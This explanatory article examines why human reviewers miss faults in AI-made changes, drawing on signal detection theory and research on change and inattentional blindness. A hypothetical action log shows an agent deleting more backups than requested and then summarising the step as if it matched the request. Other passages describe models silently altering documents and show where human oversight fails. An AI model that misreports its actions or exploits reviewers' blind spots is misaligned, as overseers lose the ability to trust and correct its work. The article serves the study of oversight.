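# Perceptual limits of people who review AI-made changes

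## What reviewers of AI-made changes do, and how misses are measured

People who review AI-made changes check what an AI system has altered, either before the change takes effect or soon afterwards. The practice is most familiar in software, where programmers check the work of coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands to carry out a programming task). Lawyers also review contracts that an AI system has redrafted, and administrators review what an agent did on their servers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

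The value of this checking depends largely on whether a reviewer catches the few bad changes in a long run of good ones. Here, a fault is a change, or part of one, that a competent and fully informed reviewer would reject. Reviewers let faults through for two broad reasons. They may not notice the fault, or they may see it but not understand what it does. A clearer display might fix the first problem without fixing the second.

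### Three things under review

Programmers mostly review diffs. A diff is a display of the lines added, removed or altered between two versions of a file, with a minus sign beside each line that goes and a plus sign beside each line that comes in:

```diff
 def refund_allowed(days_since_purchase):
-    return days_since_purchase <= 30
+    return days_since_purchase < 30
```

The shop in this example promises refunds for thirty days. With the new line, a customer who comes back on day thirty no longer gets the money. An automatic test that tries only days 10 and 45 passes with both versions. The change is easy to spot on its own, but in a real diff it might be among four hundred other lines, most of them renamed variables.

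Programmers bundle edits into a pull request, a set of code changes that someone submits for approval before it joins the main code. In the routine that *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes, one or more reviewers read the changed lines and attach comments, the author revises, and the reviewers then accept, reject or wait for another round.

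Documents work in much the same way. Suppose a company asks an AI system to tidy the wording of a forty-page supply contract, and the new draft drops a zero from the cap on the supplier's liability, reducing it from $5,000,000 to $500,000. Tracked changes would show the new figure in colour along with several hundred harmless rewordings, while a clean copy would not mark it.

An action log is the record of the steps an agent took, often with its own comments and summaries. Here an administrator, in January 2026, has asked an agent to delete backups more than 90 days old:

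```
1  list /backups                      212 files
2  select files older than 90 days    140 files
3  delete /backups/2025-*             163 files
4  check free disk space              61% free
5  summary: removed backups older than 90 days
```

Step 3 is wrong. The agent identified 140 old files but deleted 163, because the pattern in step 3 matches every backup from 2025, including recent ones. A log has no earlier version to compare it with. To catch the error, the reader has to compare the numbers in steps 2 and 3 and distrust a summary that describes the request more accurately than the result.

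Some agents stop before a step like this and show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve or refuse that one action. The prompt for step 3 would show the delete command and two buttons. The user could prevent the damage instead of finding it later in the log, but might have to decide without seeing the surrounding steps.

### How much there is to review

GitHub, the code-hosting platform, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft. That was more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). In the year to the end of September, users merged 1.3 billion pull requests, or about 108 million a month, which is 2.5 times the monthly average of 43.2 million in GitHub's *Octoverse* report for 2025. The comparison is approximate because GitHub has since recalculated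 some of its older counts. These figures also measure only activity, so a pull request for a hobbyist's project counts the same as one for a bank's payment system, and many of the requests probably have no reviewer except the person who asked for them.

Figures from inside companies give a better idea of the load on each reviewer. Meta calls a whole submission a "diff", roughly what others call a pull request. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that significant lines of code per human-landed diff (one that a person, not a bot, put into the main code) rose by 105.9% in a year, while diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth to agentic AI. Together, these increases imply about three times as many lines per developer per month as a year earlier, assuming both figures cover the same diffs. The share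 of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period, though the paper gives no figure. In some large groups, thousands of diffs were waiting for review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, pull request volume was 3.1 times its early 2025 level but the pool of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so the load on each reviewer had about doubled. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

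To learn about reviewers' experience, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had very heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Among those who answered the question, 3.4 times as many agreed as disagreed that keeping up with reviews had been difficult. Some 56% found it harder than before AI-assisted authoring, and 22% found it easier. Forty-seven percent said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

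The natural remedy is to let AI do some of the reviewing, and 82% of these developers had already used it for that. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of use and exposure, and none was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. Having used AI for review at all was weakly associated with more difficulty (r = 0.16). This is only a correlation, and the interviews suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they are overloaded. Most respondents thought that AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), so the tools may well help with individual reviews even while the queue grows. But all of this is self-reported, the response rate was 9%, and reviewers cannot report faults they never saw.

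### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers measure misses using signal detection theory, a framework that Green and Swets set out in 1966. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) notes that its use for human oversight of AI is recent. The framework covers only the detection of faults. Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that review has other purposes, such as spreading knowledge of the code and teaching junior engineers. A reviewer could do those well but score badly on detection.

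Each change is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or approves it. Flagging a faulty change is a hit, approving one is a miss, and flagging a sound change is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the fraction of faulty changes that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the fraction of sound changes that the reviewer flags.

If 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the prevalence of faults (their share of all items under review) is 1%. A reviewer with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 catches 7 of these faults, misses 3 and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 sound changes. Although this reviewer is fairly good, about seven in every eight flags are wrong, so colleagues who have to answer them may not consider the reviewer good.

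Neither rate alone measures how well a reviewer can see faults. A reviewer who flags every change, for example, has a hit rate of 1. Signal detection theory therefore assumes that each change arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty changes arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The theory models the groups as two bell curves of equal width on a scale from low to high suspicion. The reviewer flags every change above some cut-off on that scale.

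Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer tells faulty changes from sound ones, regardless of how readily they flag changes. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the centres. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging a change, and so flags fewer changes.

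Nobody can observe the curves directly, but H and F are enough to work out both quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1. For the reviewer in the example, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ = 0.524 + 1.645, or about 2.17, and c = −½(0.524 − 1.645), or about 0.56. In the picture, the cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above the average sound change and 0.524 below the average faulty one, so it is 0.56 standard deviations to the lenient side of the midpoint.

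The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because its z value is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction, replacing a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. A reviewer who caught all ten faults would be assigned a hit rate of 0.95. Ten faults are still too few for a firm estimate, because seven hits out of ten are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Experiments therefore need many more faults than ordinary work supplies in a short time.

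### Why an approval rate is not enough

A single accuracy score can mislead badly when faults are rare. The reviewer in the example judges about 95% of the changes correctly, but someone who approved all 1,000 unread would be right 99% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models as overseers, but its point applies equally to people. Accuracy can change because the judge sees the difference better or because the judge has grown more suspicious, and these have opposite implications for design.

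The approval rate, the share of changes a reviewer lets through, is even worse. The table applies the two formulas to the same 1,000 changes.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Faults caught, of 10 | Sound changes flagged, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 2.17 | 0.56 | 7 | 50 | 94% |
| Same sensitivity, readier to flag | 2.17 | 0 | 8.6 | 138 | 85% |
| Same sensitivity, slower to flag | 2.17 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 18 | 98% |
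| Flags changes at random | 0 | 1.58 | 0.6 | 56 | 94% |

The reviewer in the worked example has the same approval rate as the random flagger but catches twelve times as many faults. When only 1% of changes are faulty, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how the reviewer treats sound changes. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.05, a reviewer who went from catching no faults to catching all of them would lower the approval rate only from about 95% to about 94%. A rise in approvals might mean that the AI's work has improved, that the reviewer's criterion has gone up (rarity of faults alone tends to raise it), or that nobody is reading the changes any more. The share of permission prompts that users approve is just as hard to interpret.

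As pull requests multiplied at the company studied by He and colleagues, the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, which if anything looks like stricter review. He and colleagues warn that the merge rate means little once review has become lenient or automatic.

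The company may have lost little by this. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But they add that such measures miss many defects and incidents, and we can't tell from the figures whether the lighter review was harmless or the old reviews were not catching much either.

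To calculate reviewers' hit rate, the share of faults they catch, someone has to know how many faults there were, including those that everyone missed. Nobody knows that in everyday work, so experimenters use seeded faults, which they deliberately place among the items under review. Companies can count the defects that surface later, but few do. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 22% said that their organisations track defects that escape into production and 24% said that they track no review metrics at all. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had some interest in results that made human review look poor.

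### Where a fault gets lost

The hit rate treats all misses alike, but a reviewer can lose the missing equals sign in the refund rule at four different points.

A reviewer may miss a fault because they never looked at the line containing it. By April 2026, 32% of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company received no human review. If faults were spread evenly across all pull requests, perfect human reviewers there could have caught at most 68% of the faults. The limit may be higher at companies that choose carefully what to skip, such as Meta, which reserves automatic approval for diffs that its checks rate as low-risk. Reviewers also skip code within a pull request when they read only the first few files of a long diff and then approve all of it.

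The reviewer may instead look at the line and not notice that the sign has changed. This is the perceptual failure in the strict sense, and a reviewer who made it could honestly say afterwards that they had read the line.

A third reviewer notices the new sign but does not work out what it means for the customer on day thirty. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change to a mail product that fixed the immediate problem but would have broken the way everyone views mail nearly all the time. The team realised this only after the change had gone in. Partial understanding seems common. In the survey Kerner describes, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail.

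A reviewer may understand a fault and still approve the change because the release is due or the harm looks small. One interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Among the study's respondents, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time.

Gaube and colleagues use a similar three-way split, in which catching an AI system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The four-way split is finer and shows that the losses compound. A reviewer who succeeds nine times in ten at each of the four points has a hit rate of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

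Sensitivity and criterion do not show where a review failed. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example skips 32% of the changes at random and reads the rest as carefully as before. The hit rate drops to 0.476 and the false alarm rate to 0.034, so d′ falls from 2.17 to about 1.8 and c rises from 0.56 to 0.94. The reviewer now appears less perceptive and less willing to flag changes, although the only difference is that about a third of the work went unread. To find where a review failed, an experimenter has to record what the reviewer looked at, then ask what the reviewer saw there and how they interpreted it.

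## Change blindness: differences that nothing on the screen marks

Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between two versions when nothing draws attention to it. In the supply contract that lost a zero, the new liability cap of $500,000 looks ordinary, so someone who reads only the clean copy finds nothing to object to. To see the error, the reader has to remember the old figure and compare it with the new one. In inattentional blindness, by contrast, people miss something that one careful look at a single version would reveal, such as a marked line in a diff.

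### How people notice a change

When a cup falls off a table or a warning light comes on, the sudden change in that part of the scene draws the viewer's eyes. Vision researchers call this signal a transient. A blink, a quick eye movement, a cut in a film or a blank screen can hide it, and presumably so can scrolling down a page or closing one draft and opening the next. The viewer then has to find the change deliberately, by remembering the old version in enough detail, attending to the right place in the new one, and comparing the two.

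In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) tested how hard it is to notice a change that nothing on the screen marks. They took 48 colour photographs of real scenes and made an altered copy of each, in which one thing had vanished, moved or changed colour. The screen showed the original for 240 milliseconds and then a grey blank for 80, twice, and then showed the altered copy in the same way. This cycle repeated for up to a minute. The ten people in each experiment knew that something was changing and what kinds of change to expect, and they pressed a key when they saw the change.

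The changes were large, and without the blanks people found them in 0.9 seconds on average. With the blanks, the time depended on what had changed. Rensink and colleagues had asked five other people to describe each scene. They counted an object as of central interest if at least three mentioned it, and of marginal interest if none did. Central changes took 4.7 seconds to find. Marginal ones took 10.9 seconds, or about 17 switches between the pictures, even though they were somewhat larger in area. For example, people took 2.6 seconds to notice that a helicopter had moved, but 10.4 seconds to notice that a railing behind some people had moved about the same distance. In a few pictures, the change took more than 50 seconds to find.

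Follow-up experiments ruled out two simpler explanations: that viewers had too little time to take in each picture, and that the blanks made everything harder to see. Showing each picture for 560 milliseconds without a break hardly helped. When a word on the screen named the changing object beforehand, people found it much faster, and marginal changes took about as long as central ones, so people could see objects like the railing well enough once they knew to look for them.

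A reviewer is in one respect worse off than these viewers, who kept looking because they knew there was a change. Someone reading a redrafted contract does not know whether anything of substance has changed, and will stop at the end of the last page.

Rensink and colleagues proposed that people perceive a change only in objects they attend to, and that each new view overwrites whatever they did not attend to. Simons and Ambinder (2005) are more cautious in their short review of the field, *Change Blindness*. In some experiments, people who had just missed a change still did better than chance at recognising both the old object and the new one. They had kept at least part of the old version but had not compared it with the new one. A review tool that puts the old draft beside the new one would solve the memory problem, but if reviewers also fail to compare, they will still miss differences,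 as people do in spot-the-difference puzzles.

People can miss a change even when nothing covers it. In 1999 O'Regan, Rensink and Clark left the changing part of a picture visible but made a few small patches appear elsewhere at the moment of the change, like mud hitting a windscreen. People still missed large changes because the patches drew their attention away. Simons and Ambinder add that people can also miss a visible change if it happens gradually over several seconds. A user who watches an agent rewrite a document live, with text moving in several places at once, may therefore gain less from watching than they think.

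People may miss a change even when they are paying attention to the object that changes. In a 1998 experiment that Simons and Ambinder use as an illustration, a man with a map asked pedestrians on the Cornell University campus for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door pushed between him and the pedestrian. Behind the door, the man swapped places with one of the carriers, who went on asking for directions. Although the two men wore different clothes, differed in height by about five centimetres and had clearly different voices, only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the swap.

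All seven were students of roughly the same age as the two men. When the men dressed as construction workers and approached only students, 4 of 12 noticed. One who missed the swap said she had simply seen a construction worker. The samples are tiny, but it is plausible that people store the kind of thing they are looking at and miss a swap within that kind. A reviewer could miss a change from a $500,000 cap to a $5,000,000 cap for the same reason.

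Expertise may help reviewers notice changes. According to Simons and Ambinder, American football experts are better than novices at spotting meaningful changes in pictures of the game. By the same logic, a lawyer who knows that liability caps cause disputes should be more likely to check the cap than the colleague who asked for tidier wording.

### How well people think they would do

Most people expect to notice such changes. In 2000, Levin and colleagues asked people to predict how they would do in experiments like these. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports that participants predicted they would be 83% accurate on changes that only 11% of viewers had noticed. In a later study, some participants said that changes would "just pop out", and fewer than 15% mentioned memory when they explained their predictions.

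Beck and colleagues tried to find out where the error comes from. They showed students a photograph of a room or a table with between 4 and 11 objects in it, then a blank for a fifth of a second, then the same scene with one object replaced by another. Some students knew their task was to find the change. Others searched the scene for a pair of glasses that was never there, and heard about the change only afterwards.

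| Objects in the scene | Found the change when told to look for one | Found it when searching for glasses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 65% |
| 7 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |

The students searching for glasses had looked over the whole scene for as long as they liked, while the others had only two seconds. The searchers had probably glanced at the object that was about to change, but they were looking for something else.

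Separate groups saw the same changes with arrows pointing to them and predicted whether they would have noticed. People who imagined looking for a change predicted success 71% of the time, close to the first group's actual 78%. Those who imagined not expecting one predicted 68%, although actual detection fell far more. In a second experiment, Beck and colleagues explained the search for glasses in detail, but the predictions did not fall. People seem to predict their own performance fairly well when they are looking for a change, but badly when they are doing something else.

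A manager who asks an AI system to make a contract read better, then reads the result to see whether it does, is much like the students searching for glasses. Telling reviewers to look for changes they did not ask for might therefore help a lot. But even the students who were looking for changes found only 50% to 68% of them in scenes with nine or more objects, and a forty-page contract contains thousands of words.

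### One changed word in a passage

Change blindness occurs with text as well as pictures. Sturt, Sanford and colleagues adapted the method to text in 2004. Their readers saw a short passage, then a blank, then the passage again with one word changed. In a passage about a man with a hat, "hat" might become "cap" or "dog". Readers usually caught the switch to an unrelated word. They caught the switch from "hat" to "cap" more often when the passage had put the phrase in focus, for instance by first mentioning that everybody was wondering which man got into trouble. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues, in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, describe this as a sign that readers hold finer distinctions of meaning for a word in focus. For other words, a rough idea of the meaning seems to be enough.

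A later version of the task recorded the eye movements of 32 students at the University of Glasgow and included unchanged passages, so false alarms can be counted. The changed words were close relatives of the originals, such as "door" for "exit". Students caught 77.6% of the changes to words in focus and 65.6% of the changes to other words. Their false alarm rates were 15.6% for words in focus and 20.8% for the rest. Calculated from these averages, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.8 for words in focus and 1.2 for the rest. The criterion hardly differs (0.13 and 0.21), so focus made the students more sensitive to changes, not just readier to report them. They had not looked at the words in focus for longer on the first reading, so the advantage probably came from remembering the meaning more precisely.

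These hit rates are much better than the pedestrians'. In another experiment, which showed readers a sentence and then another version of it, those reading in a single language caught nearly every change to the subject noun. So people can notice changes in text, at least when the text is short and they are looking for a change. The Glasgow students read three sentences, knew that a word might change, and waited half a second between versions.

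Reviewers of long documents have none of these advantages. If the findings carry over, the riskiest change is one that replaces a word or number with a similar one in a clause that nobody is thinking about. Examples include changing "shall" to "may" in a delivery clause and cutting a notice period from thirty days to twenty.

### What a diff leaves to the reviewer

A diff does most of this work, so the reviewer does not have to remember anything. In the refund rule, for example, the old line is directly above the new one. The experiments so far used photographs, passers-by and short passages, so applying their results to diffs is an inference from the mechanism. If that inference is right, change blindness should persist wherever the marks don't show the old and new versions together.

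Moved code is a good example. Suppose an agent tidies a project by moving the refund rule into a file of its own:

```diff
--- a/orders.py
+++ b/orders.py
-def refund_allowed(days_since_purchase):
-    return days_since_purchase <= 30

--- a/refunds.py
+++ b/refunds.py
+def refund_allowed(days_since_purchase):
+    return days_since_purchase < 30
```

The diff marks every line of code here, but only as a deletion in one file or an addition in another. It doesn't mark the equals sign that was lost in the move. If six other files come between these two, the reviewer has to scroll, and scrolling may act like the grey blank in the flicker experiment. The agent has also described the change as a move, which gives the reviewer a reason not to compare the two blocks at all. Some diff tools recognise moved blocks, which restores the comparison.

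Marks also lose their value when every line has one. If an agent alters 10 lines of a 400-line file, the diff narrows the reviewer's search to those 10 lines. If the agent also changes the indentation throughout, the diff marks all 400 lines and the search is as long as it would be without marks. The reviewer can still compare the old text with the new, but has to do it line by line. An AI system that rephrases every sentence of a contract makes tracked changes useless in the same way.

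Some faults take effect in code that the diff does not show. Suppose an agent changes a function to return prices in dollars instead of cents. Another file, which the agent did not touch, still divides the result by 100 before printing an invoice, so customers receive invoices for a hundredth of the right amount. The diff omits that file because it has not changed. This is not strictly change blindness, because the invoice code has only one version and the reviewer has nothing to compare. To find the fault, the reviewer needs to know, or find out, what else uses the function. A clearer display of the changed lines would not help, but an automatic test that prints an invoice would probably catch the fault.

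### Documents that come back with unrequested changes

Coding agents usually provide a diff, but an AI system that edits a document in a chat window may return only the finished text. How much the missing diff matters depends on how often the text contains changes nobody asked for.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this by asking a language model to make an edit and then, in a separate session, to reverse it. In one task, the model had to split a non-profit's accounts into files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference in content is damage. The test, called DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation. Its scoring is based on meaning, not just characters. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers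 the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best of 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average. After one round trip they had lost 3% to 6%, which is closer to the loss facing a person who checks the document each time. Losses were greater in longer documents. GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 60% on documents of about 10,000.

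Models completed many round trips with almost no damage, then lost 10 points or more in a single one, a pattern the averages don't show. These large losses accounted for about 80% of the damage. In the first round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a loss this large in 6.5% of runs and GPT 5.4 in 13.9%. A user who checks the first few drafts carefully could easily find nothing wrong and decide that checking is a waste of time.

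Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, while the strongest mostly altered it. A missing section shortens a document and may break its numbering, but an altered figure leaves the layout unchanged. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but each one may be harder to notice, though the study did not test this on readers.

Models might do less damage if they made small, targeted edits instead of rewriting the whole document. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, the results got worse by 6 points on average. But the set-up was basic and the models still often rewrote whole files, so better agent software may well improve the results.

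Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly over all 20 edits. Programmers nearly always have a diff, but people who edit recipes, fiction or earnings statements often don't, even though models damaged those documents more.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a simple request to tidy some wording. The tasks deliberately required deep restructuring, and each round trip included two of them. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and progress has been fast. The final score of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. Most importantly, Laban and colleagues call the damage silent, but they measured only how much there was. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how much of the damage a careful reader would have caught.

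### Warning about, verifying and auditing AI edits

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023), an older study that put people in front of AI edits, began with a survey of 64 professionals in the United States, 80% of whom used chatbots to edit documents. Asked what they did when a chatbot returned a new version, 86% said they worked its suggestions into their own draft by hand, and 17% said they copied the new version whole (they could give more than one answer). Merging by hand is probably safer, since people who copy the new version may never look for the differences, but those who merge still have to find them by eye. The sample was small, and tools have changed since 2023.

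Laban, Vig and their co-workers then built InkSync, an editor that places each AI suggestion directly in the document. It underlines the affected words and shows insertions and deletions in colour, and the author accepts or dismisses each edit. It can also warn the author when an edit introduces new information, and suggest web searches to verify it. Afterwards, an auditor can open a view that traces all AI-generated text.

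To test the warnings, the InkSync researchers asked 35 people to customise a travel email for a particular destination and traveller, with six minutes for each version. They had secretly instructed the language model to put subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions. Participants kept out only 23.4% of the inaccurate edits when they had neither warnings nor help with verification, and 43.5% when they had both. The number of inaccurate edits they accepted fell from 2.3 per email to 1.7.

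The unassisted figure is more informative about change blindness. InkSync marked every suggestion in both conditions and added nothing to the email until the participant clicked to accept it, so nobody needed to remember an earlier version. Without assistance, participants still let through more than three-quarters of the errors, presumably because they did not know that the claims were false and did not stop to check. Marking a change draws the reviewer's attention to it, but the reviewer still has to judge it, which takes a search for facts about Madagascar or Jordan. Participants who verified an edit spent an average of 44 seconds on it.

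The warnings seem to have helped with this second problem by showing people which edits were worth a search. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or growing suspicion, since the unassisted task apparently came first. People also have little reason to be careful with an email to an imaginary traveller, so both figures could be lower than in real work.

In a third task, participants audited an email that someone else had edited. They had to mark each piece of AI text as verified, incorrect or uncertain, which helped them identify up to 73% of the inaccurate edits. The auditors only had to check the text and had a complete list of places to look, whereas the authors were also trying to write a good email. If an auditor caught 73% of the errors missed by an author who had the warnings, about 15% of the original errors would remain after both checks (0.565 × 0.27). This estimate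 is optimistic because 73% is the best result, not the average, and the auditor may well miss the same errors as the author.

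## Inattentional blindness: faults in plain view

Checking the false claims in InkSync's emails took a web search, but reviewers also miss faults that need no research. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible because attention is on something else. Suppose an agent has written a sign-up page, and the reviewer is checking that new users can register:

```diff
+    query = build_insert(email, password)
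+    try:
+        database.run(query)
+    except DatabaseError:
+        log.error("Sign-up failed: " + query)
```

If the database fails, the last line copies the user's email address and password into a log file, where other employees may be able to read them.

Unlike with the altered liability cap, a reviewer can see this fault without comparing the text to an earlier version. But a reviewer thinking about registration may read the last line as "it records errors" and move on.

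Reviewers can miss a fault in plain view for reasons other than inattention. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes six ways people can look at something and fail to see it. A reviewer might also see the last line but not know that passwords don't belong in logs. To attribute a miss to inattention, an experimenter has to show that similar reviewers notice the fault when they attend to it.

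### Gorillas on a basketball court and in a lung scan

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, analysed the responses of 192 people, nearly all undergraduates, to a 75-second video. Three players in white and three in black moved about passing basketballs, and each viewer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game and was on screen for five seconds. The viewers wrote down their counts and then answered four increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Overall, 46% had missed her.

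Half of the videos superimposed separately filmed players so that everyone looked partly transparent, which made the task harder. In the ordinary videos, 33% of viewers still missed the event. In an extra test with 12 people, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and half of the viewers missed it. The intruder crossed the paths of the players and balls that viewers were following. In similar experiments from the 1970s, which Simons and Chabris review, viewers who watched without counting always noticed the woman with the umbrella.

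Professionals doing familiar work can also miss things in plain view. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. In the last scan they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a 2023 study of expertise, recounts that only four of the radiologists and none of the novices noticed it. Eye tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at its location.

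The eye-tracking result matters most for review. Software that records how far a reviewer scrolled, or even where their eyes rested, can prove that they skipped a line but not that they noticed what was on it.

There is only weak evidence that radiologists would be better at noticing an unexpected object relevant to their work than at noticing a gorilla. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found little difference between experts and novices overall, whether or not the object was relevant to the experts' field. The results varied widely, so expertise may help a lot in some settings. It may also do harm in others, as *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports.

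### How hard the task is, and what the viewer is looking for

Simons and Chabris gave half of their viewers the harder job of counting bounced and thrown passes separately. Of these viewers, 45% noticed the event, compared with 64% of those with the easier job. In the ordinary videos the difference was smaller, 62% compared with 71%, and could have been due to chance. The meta-analysis on expertise cites ample evidence from other studies that people notice more when their main task is less demanding.

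The cause of this is less clear. According to perceptual load theory, people always use all of their attention, so any attention an easy task doesn't need goes to unrelated things. The theory therefore predicts that a hard task makes people less distractible. *Reduction in distraction due to perceptual load* reports a 2025 failure to replicate that result. It is still reasonable to expect a reviewer working through a difficult algorithm to miss more in the surrounding lines, but the theory gives no way to calculate how much more.

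What people are looking for seems to make a bigger difference. Among viewers following the team in black, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those following the team in white. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap. Participants counted how often either the black or the white squares bounced off the edges of a display, while an extra black or white shape crossed it for five seconds. When the shape was the same colour as the squares they were tracking, 29% missed it, and 87% missed it when it was the other colour.

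Code reviewers may look for some types of fault and overlook others. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 reviewers what kinds of issue they focus on. Only nine mentioned security, while 23 mentioned performance. After the survey brought up vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit), 111 said they always consider security. Some probably gave the answer that sounds responsible. Others may care about security but not have it in mind when they open a diff.

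Expectations about a particular piece of code can have a similar effect. In an interview for *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), a programmer described being tired, feeling certain of what some code contained, and skimming it the way people read a sentence without its vowels. "It's just literally not seeing an issue," the programmer said.

### Whether people who report nothing saw nothing

All of this research depends on asking people whether they noticed anything. Someone with a faint impression of a dark shape might say no out of caution, or to avoid admitting that they had stopped counting. Further questions don't necessarily help. Only one of Simons and Chabris's viewers who first said no reported the event when asked a later question, and Nartker and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to take back an answer.

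Five online experiments with more than 25,000 people tested how much people had seen of things they said they hadn't noticed. In the first, a cross appeared for a fifth of a second and people judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side. Afterwards, 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked whether it had been on the left or the right, 64% of this group answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger experiment, even people who had been highly confident that they saw nothing did better than chance.

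Some people in the later experiments had no extra object on their screens but answered the same questions. Their answers gave a false alarm rate, which let the researchers separate sensitivity from criterion. In the fifth experiment, a brightly coloured shape crossed the display for five seconds. Of the people shown the shape, 71% reported something, as did 7% of those not shown it. Sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 2.0 and the criterion (c) was 0.45, which means that people leaned towards saying no. On the standard model, a neutral criterion with the same sensitivity would have cut misses from 29% to about 16%, so caution accounts for nearly half of the observed misses. False alarms would have risen from 7% to about 16%.

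The people who said no had retained little, however. In the fifth experiment, their sensitivity to the object's shape was only 0.23, equivalent to about 55% correct on an unbiased choice between two options, and they could not reliably say which side it had been on. These are group results, so they don't show which individuals had seen something. Nartker and colleagues lean towards the view that non-noticers were partly aware of the object, but they accept that unconscious processing could also explain the results. One of the journal's reviewers, in comments published with the paper, called the conclusion "modest but important".

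So in code review, a reviewer who leaves no comment may still have noticed something. A reviewer who felt a slight doubt about the logging line and let it go has a cautious criterion. Making the line more prominent might help, but so might an easier way to report a doubt than a signed comment that a colleague has to answer. A tool could ask every reviewer which part of the change they are least sure about, much as the researchers asked people to choose left or right. Colleagues would have to deal with more false alarms, and the idea that this would help is a guess, since nobody in these experiments was reviewing code.

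### Missing input checks, before and after a warning

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' holidays. The participants saw the code as a two-pane diff in an imitation of Gerrit, a popular review tool. The invitation did not mention security.

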